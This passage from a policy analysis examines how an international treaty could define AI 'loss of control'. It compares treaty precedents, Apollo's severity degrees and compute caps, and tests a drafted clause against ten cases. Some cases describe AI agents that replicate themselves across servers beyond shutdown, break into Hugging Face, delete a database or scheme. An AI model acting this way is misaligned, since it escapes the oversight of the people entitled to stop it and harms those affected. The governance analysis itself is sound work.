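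Requiring that permission be revocable does the most to repair the qualifier. The minister's permission in case 8 stops counting when the recall fails, because she can no longer withdraw it. Her government might object that it can't comply with a rule if it learns of a breach only afterwards. This objection is fair if the rule is part of a prohibition, unless the treaty also requires a test of the recall before release, but weak if the rule is part of a duty to notify. That duty would begin only when the recall failed.

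The sentence on silence is there because people can give up authority without deciding to. *Signals in the Noise* reports that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to. Without that sentence, a company could argue that it had accepted an agent's behaviour by tolerating it for six months.

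The rule still has two weaknesses. Staff who have to renew hundreds of permissions every 90 days will probably stop reading them. And a government that runs its own systems can give itself specific, informed permission for something reckless, even though the neighbouring countries that would share the consequences have not agreed to it. The definition should therefore still include an authorised system that nobody can stop.

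### Recoverability

Knight's staff could have disconnected their trading system, and Lemkin could close his session with the coding agent. A recoverability qualifier therefore excludes both cases from the definition of loss of control. To prove that a system was recoverable, an investigator needs little more than a record of when people tried to stop it and when they succeeded.

The qualifier must refer to regaining control, not repairing the damage. Stix and colleagues also distinguish between stopping the AI system and stopping a process it has started. If a system helped somebody release a virus, engineers might switch the system off within minutes, but the epidemic could continue for years. A treaty should measure recoverability by how long it takes to stop the system, and count the epidemic under severity.

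"Within a set time" seems precise, but the answer can depend on small differences in how fast people respond. Suppose, as in case 9, that copies of an agent are spreading across servers and that their number doubles every two days. The continuous growth rate is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 a day. If hosting companies find and delete copies at a rate of *r* a day, the number still running after *t* days is

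*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>(0.35 − *r*)*t*</sup>

where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number at the start. The average copy survives for 1/*r* days. The table starts with 100 copies.

| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | About 3.3 million | Doubles every 2 days |
| 0.30 | 3.3 days | About 400 | Doubles every 15 days |
| 0.40 | 2.5 days | About 20 | Halves every 13 days |
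| 0.50 | 2 days | About 1 | Halves every 4.5 days |

At a removal rate of 0.30 the number of copies grows slowly, and at 0.40 it shrinks. To get from the lower rate to the higher one, hosts need to find and delete each copy only 20 hours sooner on average. A few more night staff or a faster form for reporting abuse could therefore change whether the case legally counts as loss of control, even though the agent is the same.

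A fixed deadline and the trend can also lead to different conclusions. If hosts remove copies at 0.40 a day, about 20 copies remain after 30 days, and the expected number takes about 86 days to fall below one. Under a definition with a 30-day deadline, this would be a loss of control even though the response is working. It would not be one under a definition based on the trend, but the trend is harder to prove because nobody can count copies they haven't found. If hosts delete more copies this week than last, the agent may be spreading or the hosts may have become better at searching. For a duty to notify, a deadline works better because applying it requires only a date and evidence of one copy that is still running.

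The same system can also be beyond one state's control and within another's. Suppose hosts in one country delete copies at a rate of 0.40 a day and hosts in a neighbouring country at 0.30. If the copies never cross the border, only the faster country clears its servers. If each new copy is equally likely to land in either country, the total doubles about every 190 days, even though the average removal rate is slightly higher than the growth rate, because surviving copies accumulate in the slower country. The faster country then can't clear its servers permanently until its neighbour deletes copies faster.

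The treaty should therefore judge recoverability by what each state can do without help. If it used the capacity of the most capable party instead, a less capable state would have no duty to notify others when it most needed assistance. But under this test, treating a loss of control as a breach would punish poor countries for having fewer engineers, so recoverability is better suited to triggering notification and help.

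Real outbreaks would not follow the formula exactly, because an agent might run out of badly protected servers and hosts have limited staff. If hosts can delete at most 50 copies a day in total, they can contain an outbreak only while fewer than about 144 copies are running, since 144 copies produce about 50 new ones a day. A host that reports on the first day may have a minor problem, but after a week there may be ten times as many copies.

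The treaty's qualifier should also exclude recovery methods whose own damage would reach the severity threshold. A government could end almost any outbreak by disconnecting its data centres, and the operator in case 10 could switch off the grid. If those options counted, people would nearly always be able to regain control.

### Severity and Apollo's three degrees

A severity threshold excludes the chatbot that breaks a shop's rules and the agent that deletes one investor's database. The most developed proposal comes from Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, who defined three degrees of loss of control using the 12 scenarios whose costs they could estimate. About half of the cost estimates came from existing studies, and the rest were the researchers' own rough calculations.

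| Degree | What it covers | Estimated damage | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

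The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Knight's loss of more than $460 million falls between the two figures, so whether it qualifies depends on which one is used.

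The scenarios offer little guidance on that choice. Even the least costly of the 12, at about $30 billion, is more than 20 times the $1.4 billion boundary, so a boundary of $5 billion or $20 billion would fit them just as well. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not exact. An American threshold is also a poor fit for a treaty among many states, since $1.4 billion is the damage from a bad storm in the United States but around half a year's output in the Gambia. The treaty could instead use a share of national income or a number of people harmed.

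A larger problem is that Stix and colleagues describe their degrees by both severity and persistence but use one cost estimate for both. They explain that the scenarios contain little information about persistence, and they consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for the cases they plotted. They also cite evidence that longer blackouts and recessions cost more. The shortcut is reasonable for comparing disaster scenarios, but it puts every scenario on the same diagonal line, so the graph cannot show a case that is high on one measure and low on the other.

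Those are the cases a drafter most needs to separate. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, nearly four times Apollo's boundary. If cost were the only measure, the update would count as a more serious loss of control than the untraceable copies in case 9, which have cost almost nothing so far, even though CrowdStrike could withdraw the update whereas nobody can stop the copies. Drafters who measure severity and recoverability separately can class the update as severe but recoverable and leave it out of the treaty.

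The strict degree of loss of control can be confirmed only after human extinction, when no government would remain to notify another under a treaty. The category can still help governments decide which risks to prevent.

The threshold has to include threatened harm to cover case 9. Governments could dispute any forecast of damage, especially in the first hours. Drafters could reduce these disputes by relying on facts instead, such as the model's results in earlier tests of hacking or biological skills and the equipment it can access. A model that had already passed an agreed level in those tests would meet the severity condition as soon as nobody could stop it. This method fails for an untested model or one that performed worse in tests than it could have, so the treaty might have to presume that an untested frontier model is dangerous.

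### If nobody has defined control

Chin and colleagues object, more basically, that researchers, companies and governments discuss losing control without first establishing what control is. If they are right, a drafter who adds four qualifiers to "loss of control" still leaves "control" undefined.

Their own definition is broad. Somebody is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. This requires an ability to set and change goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It also requires enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and parts whose goals don't conflict too much with those of the whole. When any of these fails, some control is lost. A truck driver loses some when the sun blinds him, and a government loses some when parliament is deadlocked.

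In this sense, loss of control is old and common, as when people miss trains or governments lose elections. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is at issue and at what level. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, so its crew could have lost control of four compartments while keeping control of the ship, but the iceberg opened five. The captain lost the ship and his life, but some passengers who lost their luggage still reached America.

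People can lose control without an AI system taking it. If fake evidence made with AI swamps the courts, judges lose some of their ability to run fair trials. Even perfect command of AI would not guarantee that people could get what they need, because they might lack other abilities required to get it. On this argument, a treaty concerned only with AI systems that disobey people would address just one possible cause of the problem.

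The objection applies to texts such as SB 53, whose incident-reporting rule covers "loss of control of a frontier model" without saying whose control is meant or at what level. A drafter can answer it by defining control, for the treaty's purposes, as the ability of a person with authority over a running AI system to stop it. The treaty would not have to settle what control means for judges or truck drivers, just as aviation rules can require a remote pilot to be able to command a drone without a general theory of control.

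The broader definition would also work badly as treaty text. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what "plausible" and "reliable" mean, so each government could decide for itself whether it had lost control. They intend the definition for analysis, where that flexibility is useful.

Their conclusion is more useful to a treaty drafter than their definition. They argue that societies cannot eliminate failures of control and should concentrate on whether failures die down or grow until they destroy whatever they affect. The difference between removing copies at 0.40 and at 0.30 a day is a simple example of this, and it supports making recoverability the central qualifier. They also warn that an alarmed government can cause a worse loss of control than the one it is responding to, for instance by sending troops to a tense border because an AI monitoring system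 has become unreliable. That is a good reason for the treaty to make a loss of control trigger consultation before any forceful response.

### Accidents with no broken part

The systems-engineering argument is against separating loss of control from ordinary failure. Barrett and colleagues use a method that treats accidents as the result of inadequate controls. A person or machine in charge can fail to act when necessary, act when it isn't necessary, act at the wrong time, or act for too long or too briefly. Knight's staff acted unnecessarily when they removed good code from seven servers. OpenAI acted at the wrong time when it stopped its agents eight days after the break-in.

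Loss of control can occur without a software failure. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' automatic pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Each program probably did what its owner had designed it to do. Barrett and colleagues argue that AI systems can likewise cause harm in combination, even if each one operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

If they are right, a drafter cannot exclude "software failure" as a separate category, because the bug, the badly timed decision and the catastrophe all result from inadequate controls. A treaty that covered only the catastrophe would leave out its likely causes, such as missing safety rules or supervisors who work too slowly for the machine. This is a strong argument, and the history of industrial accidents gives it more support than most claims about future AI have.

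The drafter can draw a line between the cases even if they differ only in degree. Legislators do this when they set a speed limit, although a car at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 70. The line can depend on whether some available action would still stop the system. Knight's staff could have stopped theirs but chose the wrong action, so Knight was an ordinary failure, however badly the firm had organised its controls. In case 9, every available action leaves some copies running, so the case would count as loss of control.

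This line is less clear when people have a remedy but don't know that they need it. For eight days, OpenAI could have ended the test runs but didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A treaty can cover that situation with duties to monitor and to report near misses, without broadening the definition. The systems-engineering view is better suited to those preventive duties, because inspectors who use it examine the whole arrangement of people, software and rules before anything goes wrong.

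The detailed work by Barrett and colleagues is also limited to a simple arrangement with one human controller. It does not fully address groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems with no single controller, which are a catastrophe treaty's main concerns. They leave open whether the method works for AI far more capable than people, but note that it might at least show designers that a system is uncontrollable and should not be built.

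### When every step has permission

The gradual disempowerment argument, set out by Jan Kulveit and others in 2025, is the most damaging of the three because it suggests that the worst loss of control might satisfy none of the qualifiers. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving human preferences as AI changes the incentives that drive them, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. For example, a government has to take some account of what its citizens want when it needs them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, but it would have less reason to do so if AI did the work and fought the wars.

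A whole society can lose control of AI passively, by delegating more and more to it. A company hands purchasing to AI, a ministry lets AI draft its budget, and voters approve because services improve. Each decision is lawful and probably sensible. The problem is their cumulative effect, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns people might not notice until after they have ceded their authority.

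The origin qualifier would exclude this outcome because people ordered each step, and the authorisation qualifier would exclude it because they had the right to. Every system might still have a working off switch, so each would count as recoverable. There might also be no measurable damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. That future would not meet a damage threshold set in dollars, because it would count as economic growth.

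Some researchers doubt the scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual loss of control for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption, and describes one account in which people never challenge the systems that make decisions for them. People do strike, sue and vote governments out, and some would surely do so in this scenario. The reply is that these methods work partly because employers and governments need people's cooperation, and that this need would shrink.

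*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. This excludes dependence and temporary delegation, so ordinary reliance on AI is not given an alarmist label. Like Apollo's strict degree, however, the test could not serve as a treaty trigger, because by the time anyone had shown that the loss was permanent, nobody would have the power to act on the finding.

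The rule on revocable permission is a partial answer. In case 10 the grid operator can no longer withdraw its permission without causing a disaster, so the permission stops counting and the grid again falls within the definition. But the rule applies to one operator and one system at a time. Across a whole economy, each company might be able to rehire its buyers within a year, but all of them together could not, because too few people would still know how to do the work. Each permission would then count as revocable even though the overall change could not be reversed.

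Nobody yet has a good way to measure that wider change. The research priorities listed by Kulveit and his colleagues include finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised and distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A clause that relied on such a threshold today would be guesswork. The treaty could instead require each party to report every two years which essential services it could still run without AI, how long the switch would take and how many trained people it would need. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that outsiders could track part of this through procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings.

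Chin and colleagues recommend that an organisation give an AI system more responsibility in small steps, keep a fallback, and return to the previous step if the system does worse than the people or software it replaced. Alongside the reports, a treaty could require this practice for power grids and hospitals. It would slow delegation and keep some of it reversible, but it would not help if the AI did better at every step, because the organisation would then have no reason to go back.

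## How earlier treaties handled terms that resist definition

Several treaties depend on terms that governments could not, or would not, define exactly. Some drafters left the term undefined, and others defined it by purpose, put figures in a separate document, or used a vague term only where little depended on it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments have spent more than a decade looking for a standard of human control.

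### An undefined term: "nuclear explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Negotiators deliberately left both terms undefined. Weapons laboratories run experiments that release very small amounts of nuclear energy, and early in the negotiations the nuclear powers wanted different limits on them. The United States reportedly proposed a limit equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT, and France one of more than a hundred tonnes. In 1995 both governments accepted a ban on explosions of any size, so the treaty needed no numerical limit. The US government later told the Senate that a technical definition would have been unnecessary and probably problematic.

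American officials read the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a "zero yield" ban, a phrase that does not appear in the treaty. Under this reading, an experiment is allowed as long as it doesn't produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the treaty's monitoring network can detect a one-kiloton explosion almost anywhere but not one equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT inside a steel chamber. On-site inspections can't take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by the United States, China and several other states that have not ratified it.

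The treaty has still worked fairly well. More than 180 states have signed it, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Everyone agrees that a one-kiloton blast is a nuclear explosion, so the dispute concerns only the smallest experiments.

"Loss of control" has no such agreed core. The three test cases that count as loss of control (8, 9 and 10) are all disputed, and no instrument comparable to a seismometer can detect them. If a treaty left the term undefined, governments would disagree about the central cases as well as the marginal ones.

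### Defining by purpose: chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if their types and quantities suit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) recommends the convention as a model for regulating technology with peaceful uses, because its drafters banned the weapons without stigmatising useful chemistry.

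The criterion lets the convention cover chlorine used as a weapon but not chlorine used to disinfect water. It also lets the convention cover substances that are not listed in its schedules. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the schedules did not include the Novichok agents, but the substance still counted as a chemical weapon.

States have disputed which purposes the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the convention permits. The convention's members did not declare such uses inconsistent with law enforcement until 2021, in a vote that Russia opposed.

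Purpose is a poor test for loss of control because a state's purpose can be peaceful throughout. The closest chemical parallel is Bhopal, where gas leaked from an Indian pesticide factory in 1984 and killed thousands of people. The convention's definition would not cover such a leak, since the factory kept the gas to make pesticides. That exclusion is reasonable in a weapons treaty, but a treaty on loss of control is mainly about accidents like Bhopal. OpenAI had a legitimate reason for testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face (case 5), and so did Anthropic in case 6. The AI system's own purpose would not be a better test, because tribunals have no settled way to establish it.

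Negotiators on autonomous weapons considered defining them by their intended purpose and rejected the idea. According to an automatic transcript of their September 2026 session, published by the United Nations, the chair said that their working description depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of the purpose it was designed for.

The words on types and quantities are more useful to a drafter. A laboratory that says it studies antidotes does not need a tonne of sarin, and an inspector can measure how much it has. An inspector could also check whether an AI agent's access matches its declared job. A customer-service agent, for example, does not need its own weights, the password to its monitoring logs or 500 rented servers. This check would find some dangerous arrangements before anything went wrong, but it would miss an agent that did damage using only the access its job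 required.

### Attached figures: the ENMOD convention

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, or ENMOD, followed an American attempt to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes in the Vietnam War by seeding clouds. It prohibits the hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators explained those words in a separate understanding, which they sent to the UN General Assembly with the draft:

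- "Widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or approximately a season.
- "Severe" means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

The ENMOD understanding gives rough figures for "widespread" and "long-lasting", but it mostly replaces "severe" with two other adjectives, "serious or significant". It applies only to ENMOD, which mattered immediately because another 1977 treaty used similar terms. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment, and many of its negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades.

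ENMOD's figures are untested because no state has made a formal complaint under the convention. The best opportunity to test them came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. The smoke covered far more than several hundred square kilometres, but Iraq had signed the convention without ratifying it, and lawyers doubted whether burning oil wells counted as environmental modification.

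The understanding didn't satisfy every government either, and an attached understanding can't remove ambiguity if governments also attach their own. When Turkey signed, it declared that the three terms still needed a clear definition and that it would interpret them for itself until they had one. In September 2026, its delegate similarly put on record that references to control and human judgment in the autonomous weapons text created no new legal standard.

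Figures for loss of control would be easy to write. An annex could say that people "cannot stop" a system if it is still running 24 hours after an authorised order, and the parties could revise the annex without reopening the treaty. The choice between "or" and "and" is harder. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was widespread and severe but not long-lasting, if duration means the time before the company withdrew it. The untraceable copies in case 9 have lasted for two months but have harmed nobody. Both events would count as a loss of control under ENMOD's "or", and neither would under the Geneva protocol's "and". Adjusting the figures cannot easily separate them, because they differ in kind more than in size. The drafter would have to require that a loss of control be long-lasting, instead of giving the three conditions equal weight.

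### A low trigger: the 1986 notification convention

On 28 April 1986 a radiation alarm went off at a Swedish nuclear power station. The radioactive material had come from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

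Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border or may do so. The release must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", a phrase the convention does not define or tie to a radiation level. Governments could accept such a vague condition because a state that notifies admits no breach. It has to tell the others what happened, when and where, and then send updates. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, which made it easier for the nuclear powers to join.

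The vagueness became a problem in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government ever reported one. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the release had no safety significance for other countries.

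This approach suits AI better than the previous three. An equivalent trigger for AI might be a system that its operator cannot stop, or may soon be unable to stop, and that has reached or may reach computers in another country. Under that trigger, the government in case 9 would have to call as soon as it suspected that it could not reach some copies.

Neighbours can measure radiation for themselves, though, which is how Sweden found out about Chernobyl. They would find it much harder to notice copies of an agent on a rented server abroad, and even Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had attacked it. A government that kept quiet about an AI incident would therefore be less likely to get caught.

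A border condition would also exclude fewer incidents for AI than it does for nuclear power. Most faults at nuclear plants never release anything that could reach another country, so the convention does not cover them. But any AI agent with an internet connection "may reach" another country within seconds, so a drafter would need another way to exclude minor incidents, such as a threshold for the model's abilities.

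### "Meaningful human control" in the weapons talks

The British non-profit Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, in 2013. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular arms. Human Rights Watch proposed a general duty to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force", arguing that a rule about conduct would last longer than one about particular machines.

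The Mine Ban Treaty, which has been cited as a precedent for requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons, prohibits mines that explode when a person comes near them but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. This distinction is clearer than the phrase, because an inspector can see how a mine is triggered but not how meaningful somebody's control is. For example, one officer might approve 50 targets from a list at two seconds each. Another might study a valley for a week and then release a drone to attack any tank in it. Reasonable people could disagree about which of them had more control.

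The negotiators kept changing the wording, and by 2025 their draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states whether people could exercise this indirectly, before the weapon selected a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that he then moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. States disagreed even about the word "lethal" in the weapons' name. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

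By September 2026 the phrase was "control and human judgment". The words were reordered to address an objection from Israel, whose delegate said that "human judgment and control" encouraged people to read it as requiring continuous human control. The debate appears in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore's delegate opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system", giving the example of an air-defence system that has only seconds to intercept an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need.

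The International Committee of the Red Cross took the view that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects but not necessarily the weapon itself. At the later preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said each state should decide what form human control takes.

The parties agreed on a non-binding text on 5 September. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An inspector could have tested a weapon for at least some of these properties, which is probably one reason they met resistance.

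At the review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Because all 128 parties have to agree, they settled on 21 November for two more years in which to "elaborate" a possible accord, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down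 mandate".

A treaty on loss of control would need the agreement of many of the same governments, so this precedent is discouraging. However, its negotiators would have a narrower question to settle. The weapons negotiators have to decide how much judgement a person must exercise before a strike, whereas a loss-of-control clause can simply require that a person be able to stop the system. Singapore's objection has little force against that requirement, because a crew that can't approve every interception can still switch the system off between attacks.

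Some of the detail in the weapons text would therefore transfer better than the phrase. The early September draft listed several components of human control, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. They included limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, assurances that only a person can change its targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate it. Each has an obvious equivalent for an AI agent. The minister's agent in case 8 would have failed at least the deactivation requirement.

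### Limiting what comes before

A treaty could also avoid identifying loss of control, since a ban on it would come too late. Building a powerful model takes a large number of specialised chips performing a huge number of calculations, and both are much easier to describe. Limits on them would apply while people were still in control, and inspectors would not have to work out what an AI system intended.

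*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes this approach. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft prohibits artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the parties must presume that developers are trying to build superintelligence if those developers exceed the draft's limits without permission from a new international agency.

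Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, made an earlier proposal in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" and a lower "Danger Threshold". Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform.

| Training compute | *Tentative Draft* | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | No limit set by the treaty |
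| 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed | Regulation and proof of safeguards |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report and approval | Regulation and proof of safeguards |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on training, with possible exceptions | Ban on development, possession and use |

The *Tentative Draft* also prohibits using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train an existing model. To enforce its limits, it requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost around $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

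These rules fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations at their maximum speed of 990 trillion operations a second each. Real training runs might reach 40% of that speed and so take five years. A developer with a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring would therefore struggle to train a prohibited model from scratch. But it could exceed the limit on further training in about six months, so that limit is harder to enforce.

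Two honest inspectors with the same records should get nearly the same count of training operations, which is more certainty than any definition of loss of control can offer. They still need to agree on which operations to count. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that most of its calculations did not count. The *Tentative Draft* prevents this argument by using the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations.

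The main objection is that these limits would restrict a great deal of harmless work. The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing power at which California's SB 53 applies. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Both drafts would prohibit this mid-sized model, which a company might use to translate its manuals.

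The *Tentative Draft* allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but two-thirds of a 15-member council must approve each one, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on that council. A group of hospitals that wanted to train a cancer-detection model with 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold, would still have to submit all its training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to its patients' scans.

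The restrictions would also grow over time, requiring permission for a larger number of harmless projects each year. Miotti calls his thresholds "imperfect proxies" for danger and expects to lower them as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. At that rate, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> within three years to restrict models of the same ability.

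Supporters can reply that delaying a translation model is a small sacrifice for avoiding human extinction. That is reasonable if the danger is as great and as near as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller will see the same limits as an enormous burden, and better wording will not change its mind.

A cap also leaves out some cases that a treaty on loss of control should cover. The controllers in case 10 could be small, specialised models well below the threshold of either ban, and the country would still be unable to switch them off. Limits on new training would not remove models that people have already downloaded, including ones that can copy themselves. Miotti would also prohibit possession of the largest models, but governments would find that very hard to enforce against files on private computers.

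A cap also doesn't establish when a government should warn others. Miotti's draft includes a hotline between leaders and requires governments to test plans for halting dangerous AI development. The hotline is for "matters of global security threats related to artificial intelligence", so leaders would still have to decide whether an agent that nobody could stop was such a threat.

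## A combined definition, tested case by case

This section combines the qualifiers into one definition and tests whether it sorts the ten cases better than the existing wordings do. The clause below is only an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. The square brackets mark figures that negotiators would have to settle.

> "Loss of control" means a condition in which:
>
> (a) an AI system, or any copy or successor of it, is operating;
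>
> (b) no person or body with lawful authority over it can halt it, and keep it halted, within [72 hours] of first trying to, except by means that would cause harm above the threshold in (d);
>
> (c) the condition arises from the system's own actions, which nobody specifically authorised; and
>
> (d) the condition has caused, or is likely to cause, harm above [$1.4 billion or 50 deaths].

Element (a) limits the definition to trained models and the software that runs them, and the definition still applies if the original has stopped but a copy has not. Element (b) concerns whether somebody entitled to stop the system could do so in time. It includes "keep it halted" because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns, a contained system might leave dormant copies that restart later. Element (c) excludes misuse and delegated autonomy. A permission counts only if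 it is specific, informed and revocable, and nobody is presumed to be directing the system until a party names the person who is. Element (d) excludes minor incidents and treats serious harm as likely if the system has passed an agreed level in tests of dangerous skills or runs an essential service.

In case 9, the copies on rented servers, investigators do not have to rule out a hidden criminal first, because (b) refers to "lawful authority" and not to "anyone".

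### Five wordings and ten cases

The table compares the clause with four existing wordings. It uses the newest version of the International AI Safety Report because the definition no longer refers to "no clear path" back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead covers systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". For SB 53, the table uses only the part of "catastrophic risk" about a model evading control, and its harm threshold. It leaves out limits on computing power and exemptions for government, since a treaty would replace them.

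"Arguable" means that two honest lawyers could disagree. The word in brackets after each case is the reference answer. A false alarm is a "no" case that a wording covers, and a miss is a "yes" case that it leaves out.

| Case | EU Code | S. 2938 | SB 53 | Safety Report | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Morris worm (no) | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
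| 2. Knight Capital (no) | Not caught | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| 3. Deleted database (no) | Caught | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| 4. Bun port (no) | Arguable | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| 5. Hugging Face break-in (no) | Caught | Caught | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught |
| 6. Misconfigured tests (no) | Arguable | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
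| 7. Stolen weights (no) | Arguable | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| 8. State cyber agent (yes) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 9. Copies on rented servers (yes) | Caught | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Caught |
| 10. Dependent power grid (yes) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Arguable | Not caught |
| False alarms | 2, plus 3 arguable | 4, plus 2 arguable | 0, plus 1 arguable | 0 | 0 |
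| Misses | 0 | 1 | 1, plus 1 arguable | 0, plus 2 arguable | 1 |

Case 3, the deleted database, most clearly distinguishes the EU Code and S. 2938 from the other definitions. The false alarm matters because such events are common. *Signals in the Noise* describes how researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems. They found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, or nearly four a day. Most of these would probably satisfy at least one limb of S. 2938.

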